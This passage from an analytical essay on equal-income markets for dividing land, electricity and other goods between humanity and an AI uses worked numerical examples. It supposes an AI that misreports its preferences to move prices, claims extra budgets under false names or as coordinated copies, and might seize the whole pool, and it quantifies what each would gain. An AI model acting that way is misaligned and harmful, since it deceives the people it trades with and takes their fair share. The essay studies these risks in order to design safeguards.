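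Honest groups have a similar protection. Thomson describes a test in which a group considers leaving with its equal share of the pool and dividing that share among its members. The group has a reason to leave if some division would make one member better off and none worse off. When all the members are honest, outsiders' lies cannot give them a reason to leave. By the same argument as in the efficiency proof, such a division would cost more than the members' combined budgets, but their share of the pool costs exactly that amount.

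In the example with Ana, Ben and the AI, the two humans could take two thirds of each good and hold their own market, which would give Ana a utility of 33.7 and Ben 33.6. If they stay in the market with the AI while it pretends to want land and electricity equally, Ana gets 36.3 and Ben 33.7. In larger groups, some members might prefer to leave, but they couldn't make leaving worthwhile for everyone. Trading with a manipulative AI is thus no worse for people as a group than letting it leave with an equal share.

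Unlike an honest buyer, a liar can end up worse off than under equal division. When the AI in the linear example exaggerated too much and reported 2 and 10, it got a bundle worth 1.95 to it. Half of everything would have been worth 6.5 to it, and humanity's bundle 11.05. In a Nash equilibrium, though, nobody does worse than equal division, because a liar can always switch to honesty. When both Leontief buyers lied, each ended up exactly as well off as under equal division.

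### Losses without envy

Suppose the AI makes the more cautious report of 5 and 15. Humanity gets two thirds of the land, worth 6.67 to it. The AI's bundle, all the electricity and a third of the land, would be worth 3 + 10 × 1/3 = 6.33 to humanity, so humanity doesn't envy the AI. But humanity's gains from trade shrink from 3.5 to 0.17, a loss of 95 percent.

| Humanity's utility from | Linear, AI reports 5 and 15 | Linear, AI's best lie | Cobb-Douglas, AI's best lie |
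|---|---|---|---|
| Its own bundle | 6.67 | 6.5 | 0.548 |
| The AI's bundle | 6.33 | 6.5 | 0.392 |
| Half of everything | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Its own bundle if the AI were honest | 10 | 10 | 0.606 |
| Share of gains from trade lost | 95% | 100% | 55% |

The AI doesn't envy humanity either. In a market with two buyers and convex preferences, a lie that benefits the liar never leaves it envious. If the AI preferred humanity's bundle to its own, an even mixture of the two would be at least as good for it as its own bundle. With two buyers, that mixture is equal division, which the AI could have secured by being honest, so the lie would not have benefited it. Even an auditor who knew both sides' true preferences would therefore find no envy.

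The auditor would find no inefficiency in the linear example either. Humanity would like more land, but it could pay only with electricity, and the AI already has all the electricity. Adsul and colleagues observe that lying in a two-buyer market has the same effect as changing what the buyers start with. An honest AI would need 17 of the 20 tokens to get the bundle it gets from its best lie, leaving humanity with 3. It would spend 15.4 of its 17 tokens on electricity before buying any land.

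With Cobb-Douglas preferences, the AI's best lie does waste something. It leaves the AI with 0.75 of the electricity and 0.333 of the land, and humanity with the rest. A buyer's marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one good it would give up for a little more of another, per unit. Measured in land per unit of electricity, the two rates are:

- AI: (0.8/0.75) ÷ (0.2/0.333) = 1.78
- Humanity: (0.2/0.25) ÷ (0.8/0.667) = 0.67

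When both buyers hold some of each good, the allocation is efficient only if both would trade one good for the other at the same rate. Humanity reported truthfully, so its rate matches the prices of 8 tokens for electricity and 12 for land, but the AI's rate does not. If the AI gave humanity 0.05 of the land for 0.05 of the electricity, its own utility would rise from 0.638 to 0.650 and humanity's from 0.548 to 0.555. The AI can't ask the organiser for this exchange without giving up the false report that made its electricity cheap.

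A small fall in utility can also wipe out a large share of someone's gains from trade. When the AI lied in the market with Ana and Ben, Ben lost only 3 percent of his utility, but this was 73 percent of his gains because he had gained so little from trade.

The envy test misses all this partly because it gives only a yes or no answer. Thomson describes a finer measure, the factor by which another participant's bundle would have to grow before someone envied it. In the linear example, this factor is 3.3 for humanity when the AI is honest, 1.05 when the AI reports 5 and 15, and 1 when it tells its best lie. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the AI's best lie reduces the factor from 2.3 to 1.4. Humanity could calculate the current factor from its own preferences and the two bundles, but it would need to know the AI's true preferences to calculate what the factor would have been if the AI had been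 honest.

### Is an envy-free outcome fair?

People who think fairness is about opportunities can argue that humanity has no complaint, because both sides had the same number of tokens and faced the same prices, so each could have bought the other's bundle. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, defend the equal-income market on the principle that the pool should give everyone equal opportunities, and contrast this with a rule that equalises welfare. Dworkin's theory is in the same tradition, and the *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian says that his ideal of equality relies heavily on the economists' idea of envy-freeness.

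The best argument for this view is that nobody is entitled to particular prices. Everyone's share depends on what others happen to want. If the AI had really valued electricity at 5 and land at 15, humanity would have received the same two thirds of the land, and few people would call that unfair.

Sometimes even honest bids don't settle the prices. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, gives an example in which Bob and John divide six baskets of eggs and six bottles of wine. Bob might get four baskets and either one or two bottles, with John getting the rest. The market clears and neither envies the other in either case, so Dworkin could accept both. In the human-AI examples, however, a liar can't be defended as only picking one acceptable outcome over another. All the preferences in those examples are homothetic, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin note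 that each participant's utility is then the same in every equal-income equilibrium. Honest bidding would therefore have given humanity a definite utility, and the lie left it with less.

The opposing view is that fairness also requires a fair share of the gains from trade. In 1978 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a test for this called egalitarian-equivalence. An allocation passes if there is a single reference bundle that every participant finds exactly as good as their own. Thomson explains that nobody could dispute the fairness of giving everyone identical bundles, so an allocation that everyone finds just as good as that should be fair too. The identical bundles can be hypothetical and may add up to more than the pool contains.

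A natural reference bundle is some fraction of the whole pool, and measuring against it reveals the harm that the envy test misses. In the linear example with honest reports, each side values its bundle as much as 77 percent of the pool. The AI's best lie raises its own figure to 85 percent and lowers humanity's to 50 percent. In the Cobb-Douglas example, both sides start at 61 percent, and the AI's best lie raises its figure to 64 percent and lowers humanity's to 55 percent.

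The best argument for sharing the gains is that both sides create them. In the linear example, the AI can have all the electricity and still leave humanity better off than under equal division only because humanity prefers land. It is hard to see why the AI should keep nearly all the benefit. Like Dworkin's traveller who hated plovers' eggs and claret, humanity doesn't want anyone else's bundle, but it does want the land it could have bought at honest prices.

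However, some people can gain nothing from the equal-income market even when everyone is honest. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example with three goods and four people. Three people each want a different good and nothing else, while the fourth likes all three goods equally. The market gives each of the first three people three quarters of their good, which is three times their equal share. The fourth gets a quarter of each good, the same as under equal division. Humanity could likewise gain nothing in an honest market if its tastes were as flexible as hers, so a lack of gains does not prove that anyone lied.

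An egalitarian rule divides the pool so that everyone's bundle is worth the same fraction of the whole to them. Here it would give each of the four people half of what they want. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept that the market can validly be criticized for failing to reward the fourth person. But they think the egalitarian rule gives her too much, since she receives half of every good when her equal share is a quarter.

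They also show that the egalitarian rule is easier to manipulate. In a market with linear values, exaggerating your interest in a good that you don't buy changes nothing, so long as you still don't buy it. Under the egalitarian rule, even a small exaggeration of this kind benefits the liar and hurts everyone else. If the AI in the linear example raises its stated value for land from 3 to 4, the market outcome stays the same, but the egalitarian rule gives the AI about 5 percent of the land. If the AI copies humanity's values exactly, both rules give it all the electricity and 35 percent of the land. Replacing the market with the egalitarian rule would not protect humanity from this lie, which is the AI's best, and would let the AI gain from smaller lies too.

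Using the egalitarian test only to audit the market wouldn't work either, because the auditor would have to rely on the reports. If the AI reports 5 and 15, its bundle appears to be worth 50 percent of the pool to it, while humanity's is worth 51 percent to humanity, so the auditor would conclude that humanity did slightly better.

The two ideas of fairness can conflict. Thomson notes that in some cases with more than two participants, every efficient allocation that passes the egalitarian test gives one participant at least as much of every good as another, and more of at least one good. The participant with less would envy the other. With two participants and convex preferences, an efficient allocation that gives both the same fraction of the pool, by their own valuations, is always envy-free. An allocation can therefore pass both tests if humanity acts as one buyer and trades with one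 AI, but this may not be possible if billions of people take part separately.

Still, someone who cares only about equal opportunities has a reason to object to the AI's lie. Both sides faced the same prices, but only the AI chose them, and Dworkin's justification for prices doesn't cover prices based on a false report. Humanity was also allowed to lie, but would have found a collective lie much harder to organise. Equal numbers of tokens provide little equality of opportunity when only one side can use them to move prices. The absence of envy shows that humanity could have bought what the AI bought, but it is weak evidence that the prices were fair.

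### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof assumes that people know what they want. Bogomolnaia and Moulin point out that most people can't form very detailed preferences over combinations of goods. Just 6 objects make 64 combinations, and 10 make 1,024. Websites that help people divide things therefore ask users to spread 100 points over the goods and treat the points as linear values. This is practical, but users can't express that farmland is worth little without water. Someone whose points misdescribe their preferences is in the same position as someone who lies, and may envy others or do worse than equal division. In an extreme case, if humanity got its tastes badly wrong and reported 10 for electricity and 2 for land, it would end up with 65 percent of the electricity, worth only 1.95 to it.

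People who are unsure can safely ask for the goods in the same proportions as the pool contains them. If the organiser accepts such a report, one budget buys exactly one *n*th of everything at any prices. They give up the gains from trade and might envy someone else's bundle, but they are sure of an equal share without knowing anything about their own tastes.

The guarantee also depends on who reports. If humanity reports as a single buyer, the guarantee covers that buyer's stated preferences, not those of every person it represents. Someone who mainly wants electricity could get very little from a bloc that spends everything on land. If an AI assistant reports on a person's behalf, the guarantee applies to whatever preferences the assistant states. The guarantee also doesn't protect people from an AI that persuades them to want less valuable things before the market opens, since they would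 then report their new preferences honestly.

Budgets must be equal too. If the AI obtains several budgets, humanity is guaranteed a smaller fraction of the pool, proportional to its share of the tokens. The guarantee also covers only goods in the pool, so equal division is worth less if someone withholds valuable goods. For linear values, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that adding goods to an honest equal-income market never makes anyone worse off, so no honest participant would have a reason to want a smaller pool.

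Finally, the organiser must calculate the prices correctly, and everyone must accept the result. Sceptics doubt that a superintelligent AI would. Property rights last only while someone powerful enough upholds them. The Aztecs' wealth, for example, did not protect them from better-armed Spaniards. An AI that could keep the whole universe would have little reason to leave part of it to humans. Several AIs might find it useful to respect one another's property, but they could leave humans out. Even an AI that honoured contracts might persuade people to sign their shares away. These worries would be less serious if developers built AI systems that reliably obeyed the law, since existing institutions might then survive.

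Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an AI with no concern for humans may have reasons not to take everything. In his model, humans own zinc, which the AI can either buy or steal. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but humans can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only part of what they have, so that they stay. If they can't leave, a patient AI taxes them, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more. For example, if stealing everything brought the AI 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, while taxing brought 30 every year, it would tax as long as it valued a unit of income next year at least 78 percent as much as a unit this year.

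In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI deals with humans only once. The humans can then produce only enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance for more. He concludes that the AI takes everything only if punishment, escape and patience all fail.

This answers part of the sceptical case, but it fits the equal-income market poorly. In Thompson's model, when humans can't punish theft or leave, the AI's interest in what they will produce later protects them. But the pool consists of things that already exist, such as land, sunlight and distant galaxies. Humans don't produce these things, so they can't deter an AI from seizing them by threatening to stop production. Threatening to withhold other work would help only if the AI still needed that work. Where the AI skims or taxes, humans keep something, but the AI decides how much, and their share may be far from equal.

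Punishment therefore matters most for the market, and how much of it humans need depends partly on how much manipulation they allow. In the linear example, the AI would get a utility of 13 by seizing everything, 11.05 by lying in the market and 10 by being honest. If it can lie, it gains 1.95 more by seizing everything, so a punishment that lowers its utility by more than that is enough to keep it in the market. If a rule made lying impossible, it would gain 3 more by seizing everything, and humans would need a stronger punishment.

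## How large a participant must be to move prices

In most of the examples so far, the AI has had half of all the tokens and could gain by misreporting, but one participant among three million could not. Between these extremes, the gain from a misreport depends on the participant's share of the spending on each good. For buyers with Cobb-Douglas preferences, who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, a short calculation gives the exact relationship.

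### Share of spending as the measure of size

Suppose a buyer spends *x* tokens on electricity and everyone else together spends *y*. The whole supply then costs *x* + *y*, and the buyer gets the fraction *s* = *x*/(*x* + *y*) of it, which is also its share of all spending on electricity. Let *w* be the fraction of its budget that it would spend on electricity if it were honest. Electricity then adds *w* ln *s* to the logarithm of its utility, and a small increase in spending adds, per token,

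*w*(1/*x* − 1/(*x* + *y*)) = *w*(1 − *s*)/*x*.

The buyer's report is best when this figure is the same for every good, since otherwise the buyer could gain by moving tokens from one good to another. A price-taker treats *x* + *y* as a fixed price and ignores the second term, so it equalises *w*/*x* by spending in proportion to its true weights.

The formula includes the factor 1 − *s* because an extra token also raises the price of the electricity the buyer was already getting. In the earlier example with two buyers and 10 tokens each, an honest AI spends 8 tokens on electricity and 2 on land. It accounts for 80 percent of the spending on electricity and 20 percent on land, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2/8 = 0.02 for electricity and 0.2 × 0.8/2 = 0.08 for land. An extra token is therefore worth four times as much on land as on electricity. At the AI's best report, which puts 6 tokens on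 electricity and 4 on land, both figures are 0.033.

Only differences in *s* between goods matter. If the AI had the same tastes as everyone else, its share of spending would be the same for every good, the factors would cancel, and it would do best by being honest even if it had 90 percent of the money. The AI also has no reason to lie if it wants only one good, such as electricity, because a lower price would leave it with tokens it had no use for. A participant has market power here only if it accounts for a large share of the spending on one good and also wants another.

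### From one budget to ninety

Now suppose there are 100 equal budgets. A single AI controls *k* of them, and separate, honest humans have the rest. As before, the AI's true weights are 0.8 for electricity and 0.2 for land, and the humans' are the reverse. If σ = *k*/100 is the AI's share of all the money, the condition above gives its best reported weight on electricity as

(0.8 + 0.2σ)/(1 + σ).

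| Budgets the AI controls | Its best reported weight on electricity | The AI's gain | Each human's loss | Share of each human's gains from trade lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 25 | 0.680 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 34% |
| 50 | 0.600 | 5.2% | 9.6% | 55% |
| 90 | 0.516 | 2.8% | 37% | 79% |

The AI has some market power however small its share of the money. While that share is small, the AI's gain from lying grows roughly with the square of the share, so doubling its budgets roughly quadruples the gain. To gain 1 percent, the AI needs about 12 percent of the money.

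The AI's gain from lying peaks at about 5.5 percent, when it has around 60 of the budgets, and then falls, because a very rich AI gets most of the pool even if it is honest. The harm to each human keeps growing. With 90 budgets, an honest AI would spend 72 tokens on electricity for every 2 that the humans spend. Land would be cheap for the humans, who would be 89 percent better off than under equal division. The AI's lie nearly doubles the price of land and cuts that advantage to 19 percent. An organiser who judged the danger by the AI's gain would rank this market as about as dangerous as one where the AI has 25 budgets, although each human loses twenty times as much.

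The values in the last column are larger than one might expect for a small AI. When the AI has 10 budgets, most of the humans' trading partners are other humans with identical tastes, so honest trade makes the humans only 1 percent better off than equal division. The AI's lie removes a sixth of that gain.

### Power over a single good

Because the formula uses the share of spending on each good, a participant with little money overall can still have power over a good that few others want. Suppose the AI has one of the 100 budgets and, if it acted honestly, would split it equally between land and telescope time. Everyone else combined spends a tenth of one budget on telescope time and the rest on land. The AI then accounts for five sixths of the spending on telescope time.

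The participant's best report puts only 23 percent of its budget on telescope time. It gets 70 percent of the available time instead of 83 percent, but it also gets 53 percent more land, and its utility rises by 13 percent. In the market for electricity and land, an AI with one budget gained 0.01 percent. For the same reason, a buyer with 1 percent of the money nearly doubled its utility in the linear example.

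*Efficient and fair trading mechanisms for resource exchange in market design* (2020) makes the same point about a different exchange method: in a finite market, a participant may be able to manipulate the outcome if its endowment is scarce or its preferences are unusual, but this is less likely when many others resemble it. An AI might well have unusual preferences. For example, it could want particular datasets, isotopes or orbits that hardly any human would buy.

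Local power harms others less than its profitability suggests, because a small participant can take only a little from each of them, whatever it reports. In the telescope example, the AI moves about a quarter of one budget into land, which raises the price of land by 0.3 percent. The few other people who want telescope time benefit because its price falls by 45 percent.

### Why large markets encourage honesty

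Economists have long argued that price-taking is reasonable in large markets, and since the 1960s they have proved several versions of this claim. The versions differ in their definitions of "large" and in their conclusions.

*Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) represents traders as points on a line. Total demand is then an integral, and changing one trader's demand does not change the integral, so no individual can affect prices at all. Aumann argued that a finite market cannot, strictly speaking, be perfectly competitive, because each participant has some influence.

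Aumann's theorem concerns coalitions. A division of the goods belongs to the core if no group could take the goods its members started with, redistribute them among themselves, and make every member better off. In an equal-income market, we can treat each participant as starting with an equal fraction of the pool, so the core is closely related to the earlier test of whether a group would want to leave with its share. Aumann proved that with a continuum of traders, the core consists of exactly the outcomes that price-taking can produce, called competitive outcomes. Hammond (1998) states a corresponding result for misreporting, that in smooth economies with a continuum of participants, nobody can gain by misreporting in a competitive market.

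Aumann assumed that the market has no "atoms", which are single traders who each make up a positive fraction of the whole market. In the rest of this section, a "large" participant is an atom, and its share of total spending does not shrink as others join. Aumann gave General Motors as an example of a participant too significant for his model, and suggested representing many real markets as a mixture of large traders and a continuum of small ones.

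Real markets are finite, and in a finite market a consumer can generally gain by lying to manipulate prices while the rest of the economy stays the same. In *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) showed that this gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided the economy either grows by replication or approaches one in which equilibrium prices respond continuously to changes in who takes part. Without that continuity, even a tiny participant might move the market to very different prices.

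The theorem applies only to growth by replication, which copies every participant. Merging a hundred copies of the two-buyer market would give a market with 100 separate AIs, each holding half a percent of the tokens. One of them could then gain only about 0.0003 percent by lying if all the others were honest. If instead the human population grew a hundredfold while a single AI kept half of all the tokens, the AI's best lie would still gain it 5 percent.

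Even if each participant gains little by lying, many small distortions might add up to a bad outcome when everyone is free to lie. Jackson and Manelli (1997), in *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies*, studied this possibility by letting each consumer report any demands that would do at least as well as the truth in some situation the consumer finds plausible. They identified conditions under which, as the economy grows, all the resulting prices and allocations approach those under honest reporting. The result is strong because it does not require participants to reach a Nash equilibrium or to guess correctly what others will do.

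#### Strategy-proofness in the large

Market designers most often use a more recent version, which *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposed as a weaker standard than strategy-proofness. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, and the equal-income market is not. The weaker standard requires that a participant who takes prices as given always wants to report truthfully. Formally, when the other participants' reports are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every possible type a positive probability, then for any ε > 0, no misreport should raise a participant's expected utility by more than ε once the market is large enough.

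In an earlier draft, Azevedo and Budish distinguish manipulations that persist however big the market gets from those that vanish as it grows, and argue that designers should worry mainly about the first kind. They put competitive markets in the second group. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) proves that manipulations vanish in the equal-income market, using a model where *n* people arrive at random, the number of different goods stays fixed, and the supply of each good grows in proportion to *n*.

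The proof first shows that one person's effect on prices shrinks as the market grows, and then that no price approaches zero. The second step matters because of local power. If almost nobody wanted a good, its price would be close to zero and a single buyer could change it by a large percentage. The proof assumes that people arrive at random from a sufficiently varied population, so every good attracts many buyers once the market is large enough. The telescope example violates that assumption because the AI remains almost the only customer.

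A large AI violates the other assumptions too. An AI that controls half the budgets is not one random draw among *n*, and its share does not fall as *n* rises. Even if the budgets belong to nominally separate agents, their reports are not independent draws when the same model writes them all.

The guarantee also requires budgets that do not depend on reports. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) studies a task-assignment market that adjusts workers' budgets to balance their workloads. Adding more workers stabilises the prices, but workers can still profit from lying because a small change in a report can make a budget jump. Equal budgets fixed in advance avoid this problem, but an organiser would create it by giving extra tokens to participants who state greater needs.

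*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) criticises large-market guarantees of this kind for limiting each participant's gains separately and then relying on the assumption that everyone will be content with a nearly optimal report. As with the limits on the incentive ratio, this assumption is safer for people than for a superintelligent AI. Computer searches for profitable misreports help to show how big a market must be before the remaining gains become negligible.

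#### A bound with a number in it

Most of these theorems describe what happens in the limit, but Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, give a bound for any particular Fisher market. They define a market's largeness, *L*, as the total of all budgets divided by the largest budget. For a market with *m* goods, they prove that the budget-weighted geometric mean of buyers' utilities in any equilibrium of the misreporting game is at least *e*^(−*m*/*L*) times what it would be if everyone were honest.

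The proof is like the earlier one for linear values. If a buyer stops lying and reports its values truthfully, no price rises by more than the largest budget in the market. So when all budgets are small compared with the total, each buyer could get nearly its honest bundle.

For two goods and 100 separate participants with equal budgets, *L* is 100 and the bound guarantees 98 percent of the honest average. If one AI controls 10 of the budgets, *L* falls to 10 and the guarantee to 82 percent. If it controls 50, *L* is 2 and the guarantee is 37 percent, which is weaker than the 50 percent that Brânzei and colleagues had already proved for linear values and equal budgets. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound allows. When both Cobb-Douglas buyers lied, for example, each lost 4 percent. But the guarantee is weak once a single participant is large, and weaker still when there are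 many kinds of goods. A pool of 1,000 different goods would need an *L* of many thousands for a strong guarantee.

Cole and Tao's result covers linear and Cobb-Douglas preferences, and others for which a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for the rest. It does not cover Leontief preferences, where buyers need goods in fixed proportions. Cole and Tao point out that some Leontief markets have equilibria that lose a factor of at least *m* even when *L* is large. A market with many small participants can therefore still have bad equilibria.

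The bound also extends to participants who play repeatedly and adjust their reports with a learning algorithm, as software agents might well do. This version requires a minimum price for each good, so that no price gets too close to zero.

### Markets with a few large traders

All these results require each participant's share to be small or to vanish. In the early 1970s, economists followed Aumann's suggestion and added large traders to his continuum. Some of their results seem to show that large traders are harmless.

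In *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Shitovitz (1973) proved that if a market has two large traders of the same type, its core (the set of outcomes that no group would want to leave) contains only competitive outcomes. Traders are of the same type if they have the same preferences and, allowing for size, the same starting goods. Suppose two AIs with identical tastes each had a quarter of the tokens, and a crowd of humans had the rest. Every outcome in the core would then be one that could have arisen if all the traders had taken prices as given.

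*A simple proof of the equivalence theorem for oligopolistic mixed markets* shows that the core does not change if each large trader is split into a continuum of tiny ones. Aumann's theorem then applies to the resulting market. The economic reason is rivalry between the large traders. If one AI held out for better than competitive terms, a group of humans could make a deal with the other AI and exclude the first. *Atoms Revisited*, on the HET Website, an online guide to the history of economic thought, compares the two traders to neighbouring vendors who both sell Coke.

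*Atomic Cournotian Traders May Be Walrasian* (Codognato, Ghosal and Tonin, 2014) restates a related theorem by Jean Gabszewicz and Jean-François Mertens, under which a market can still be competitive with a single large trader, provided that some small traders are of the same type. By that standard, an AI with nearly half the money would be harmless if a few humans shared its tastes.

#### When the large trader is unique

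When a large trader has no rival of the same type, the core can include very unequal outcomes. In an example from Shitovitz (with the goods renamed), one large trader owns 4 units of electricity and many small traders together own 4 units of land. Everyone's utility is the square root of their land plus the square root of their electricity. In the competitive outcome, each side has 2 units of each good. But the core also includes an outcome in which the large trader has 3 units of each and the small traders together have 1 of each. This leaves the small traders only as well off as if they had kept their land, since √1 + √1 = √4.

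At the prices that would support this division, one unit of land for one of electricity, the small traders give up goods worth 4 and receive goods worth 2. Shitovitz proved that in any core outcome of a market with large traders, a small trader's final bundle is worth no more than its starting bundle.

Clark (2021), in *Core equivalence with large agents*, proved a result for traders with linear values. Suppose many small traders have the same tastes and starting goods, a single large trader differs from them, and there are gains from trade. Then the core always contains an outcome that no prices could produce if everyone behaved honestly. In this outcome, the large trader gets as much as possible while each small trader is exactly as well off as without trade.

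In the earlier linear example, when each side starts with half of the pool, Clark's construction gives the same division as the AI's most profitable lie. So when the AI has no rival like itself, an outcome can be in the core and still leave humanity as badly off as any misreport by the AI could.

In the Cobb-Douglas example with equal budgets, the core includes outcomes that are worse for humanity than the result of any lie by the AI. In one, the AI gets a utility of 0.70 and humanity gets 0.5, the same as under equal division. The AI's best lie gives it only 0.638 and leaves humanity with 0.548. *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023) adapts a similar result from Shitovitz (1997). For any outcome that a monopolist with real market power can reach by choosing how much to sell, some core outcome is better for the monopolist and no better for the small traders.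 This is because the core allows any deal a group might strike, including a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In an equal-income market, the AI can only submit a report, and the organiser then sells to everyone at the same prices.

#### Monopolists who do worse

A monopolist can also end up in a core outcome that it likes less than ordinary competition. Shitovitz asked whether a single large trader always does at least as well in the core as in the competitive outcome that is worst for it. Aumann's *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973) showed with three examples that it does not always do so.

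*Advantageous monopolies* (1977) later narrowed Aumann's puzzle. It considers one large trader facing small traders who all start with the same goods and have the same preferences. It proves that if the small traders are all treated equally, or if their preferences are homogeneous, then for every core outcome there is a competitive outcome that the monopolist likes no better. The preferences in the human-AI examples are homogeneous, so the puzzle does not arise there.

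According to Busetto and colleagues, Aumann found his examples counterintuitive and took them as a sign that the core fails to show a monopolist's power. He wanted a theory in which small traders respond to prices and the monopolist chooses the prices that suit it best. Busetto and colleagues build a two-good model of this kind, in which the monopolist decides how much of its good to offer. The monopolist never does worse than under competition, and the small traders never do better. This agrees with common sense and with what happens when an AI misreports to an equal-income market, since the AI can always report honestly instead.

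### Whether the core answers the worry about lying

The harmlessness results do not show that a large AI would report honestly. The core is defined using participants' true preferences, with no reports, organiser or rule for setting prices. Koutsougeras and Ziros make this criticism of the core in general in *Non Walrasian Decentralization of the Core*. Prices appear in the theorems only as numbers that support an outcome, so the theorems do not show whether a participant could profitably change them. Koutsougeras and Ziros address this for large finite economies by showing that core outcomes are nearly Nash equilibria of a game with explicit trading rules. However, their model keeps everyone's starting goods within fixed limits as the population grows, so every trader becomes small relative to the market.

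Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts (1980), in *Oligopoly and Competition in Large Markets*, objected to using the core for markets with large traders. According to Codognato and colleagues, the three found Shitovitz's result so counterintuitive that they replaced the core with a game in which each trader chooses how much to offer. In this game, small traders have a negligible effect on prices, but two identical large traders keep their market power as long as both want some of each good.

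Codognato and colleagues studied a market with two goods where each trader starts with only one of them. They found that the game gives a competitive outcome if and only if every large trader ends up demanding none of one of the goods. Otherwise, the rate at which a large trader can exchange goods differs from the market price by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the trader's share of everything offered of the good it sells. The same factor appeared in the formula for misreporting.

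In one example, a large trader has two thirds of the supply of one good, and small traders of the same type have the other third. The small traders' presence guarantees that the core contains only the competitive outcome, in which the large trader sells about 1.46 of its 4 units. But the large trader would still do better to sell only 0.95, which would raise the price of its good by 17 percent.

The same calculation is possible for misreporting. Suppose AIs with identical tastes together control 50 of the 100 budgets, the humans report honestly, and each AI chooses its best report given what the others report.

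| How the 50 budgets are divided | Each human's loss |
|---|---|
| One AI with 50 | 9.6% |
| Two AIs with 25 each | 3.6% |
| Ten AIs with 5 each | 0.6% |
| Fifty AIs with 1 each | 0.1% |

Dividing the budgets between two AIs prevents more than half of the harm, because each AI bears the full loss from shifting its own tokens away from electricity, while the other shares the benefit of the lower price. Some harm remains, although Shitovitz's theorem predicts none with two or more AIs. How much remains depends on the size of each AI. If one had 49 budgets and an identical honest rival had 1, the larger AI's best reported weight would be 0.61, almost the same as the 0.60 it would choose with all 50.

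When large participants have opposite interests, their attempts to move prices can cancel out. Julien and Tricou (2006), in *A note on price-taking and price-making behaviours in pure exchange economies*, argue that competition might therefore describe markets in which the two sides have roughly equal power. Their results show that prices can return exactly to the competitive level, but both sides are then worse off than under honest competition because each has offered too little. The same happened when the AI and humanity both lied about Cobb-Douglas preferences. An organised human bloc could offset an AI's effect on prices, but it could not recover the trades that both sides had given up.

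More AIs of the same kind would reduce the harm without this waste, provided that each chose its report separately.

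## Copies, coalitions and false names

How well equal budgets limit market power depends on who counts as a participant. With *n* participants, none can account for more than 1/*n* of all spending, so in a market with a million budgets nobody has much influence over the price of anything that many others want. But an AI system can run as one program or as a billion copies that all want the same thing, so whoever decides how many budgets it gets determines how large a share of spending it can control.

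### One budget or four hundred

Suppose 100 people share a pool of electricity and land with an AI system that runs as 400 copies. As before, honest people would spend 20 percent of their tokens on electricity and 80 percent on land, and the AI would do the reverse. The organiser could hand out tokens in three ways:

- Per bloc: humanity gets half of the tokens, divided equally among the 100 people, and the AI system gets the other half.
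- Per head: each person gets one budget, and so does the AI system as a whole.
- Per copy: each person and each copy gets one budget.

The table shows what the people get under each rule, expressed as the fraction of the whole pool that they would find as good as their combined bundle. The last two columns show the results when the copies report jointly and choose the lie that benefits them most.

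| Budgets | The AI's share of the tokens | What people are sure of | What they get if the AI is honest | What they get if it lies | Fall in the price of electricity when it lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per bloc | 50% | 50% | 61% | 55% | 20% |
| Per head | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.03% |
| Per copy | 80% | 20% | 33% | 23% | 31% |

Here, giving each copy a budget hurts people more than the copies' lying does. Switching from budgets per head to budgets per copy reduces the people's share from 99 to 33 percent even if every copy is honest, and the joint lie reduces it by another 10 percentage points. If each copy instead chose its best report separately, lying would reduce people's utility by only about 0.03 percent, but they would still be guaranteed no more than a fifth of the pool.

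A rule that gives each copy a budget also rewards copying. With 9,900 copies, the people would be sure of only 1 percent of the pool. An AI needs only computing power to copy itself, so it would have a reason to run as many copies as possible on the day of the count, even if most had nothing to do.

Assigning budgets by bloc removes that reward only if the number of blocs is fixed. If two companies' systems each counted as a bloc, humanity's share would fall from a half to a third, and with ten systems it would fall to an eleventh. Developers would then have a reason to present one system as several.

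Giving the 400 copies a single budget to share protects people best in this example, but it is fair only if the copies together have no greater claim than one person. If the copies were conscious beings with separate lives, each would have its own claim but get only a four-hundredth of a person's budget. The theory of equal-income markets can't settle whether each copy has its own claim, because its proofs take the list of participants as given.

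### Three ways to control many budgets

An AI could come to control 400 of 500 budgets in three ways. Its copies, each entitled to a budget, might form a coalition and choose their reports jointly. A single AI might use false-name bidding, posing as 400 participants to collect budgets it has no right to. Or the rules might openly give one AI 400 times as many tokens as a person.

The prices and the division of the goods could be identical in all three cases, but people would have different grounds for complaint. If the copies form a coalition, each person still gets what the rules promised: a bundle at least as good as one five-hundredth of the pool and no worse than any copy's. People can object to the copies' joint lie or to the decision to count copies, but nobody has obtained a budget by fraud.

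If the AI invents 399 names, each person's guaranteed share of the pool falls from a 101st to a 500th. An auditor who compared bundles name by name would find nothing wrong, because nobody envies any single name's bundle. The envy appears only when somebody adds up what the AI holds under all its names. With openly unequal budgets, by contrast, everyone can see who received more and can argue about whether the reasons were good enough.

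An AI can also gain far more from false names than from lying about its preferences. With one budget among 101, it gains about 0.01 percent by misreporting what it wants. Obtaining a second budget under a false name, and reporting honestly under both names, raises its utility by 94 percent. With 399 false names, its utility is 37 times what it was with one budget, and a joint lie about its preferences would raise that only to 39 times. The limits on the incentive ratio do not prevent this, because they apply to a participant whose budget is fixed.

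### Salomon Brothers and the 35 percent limit

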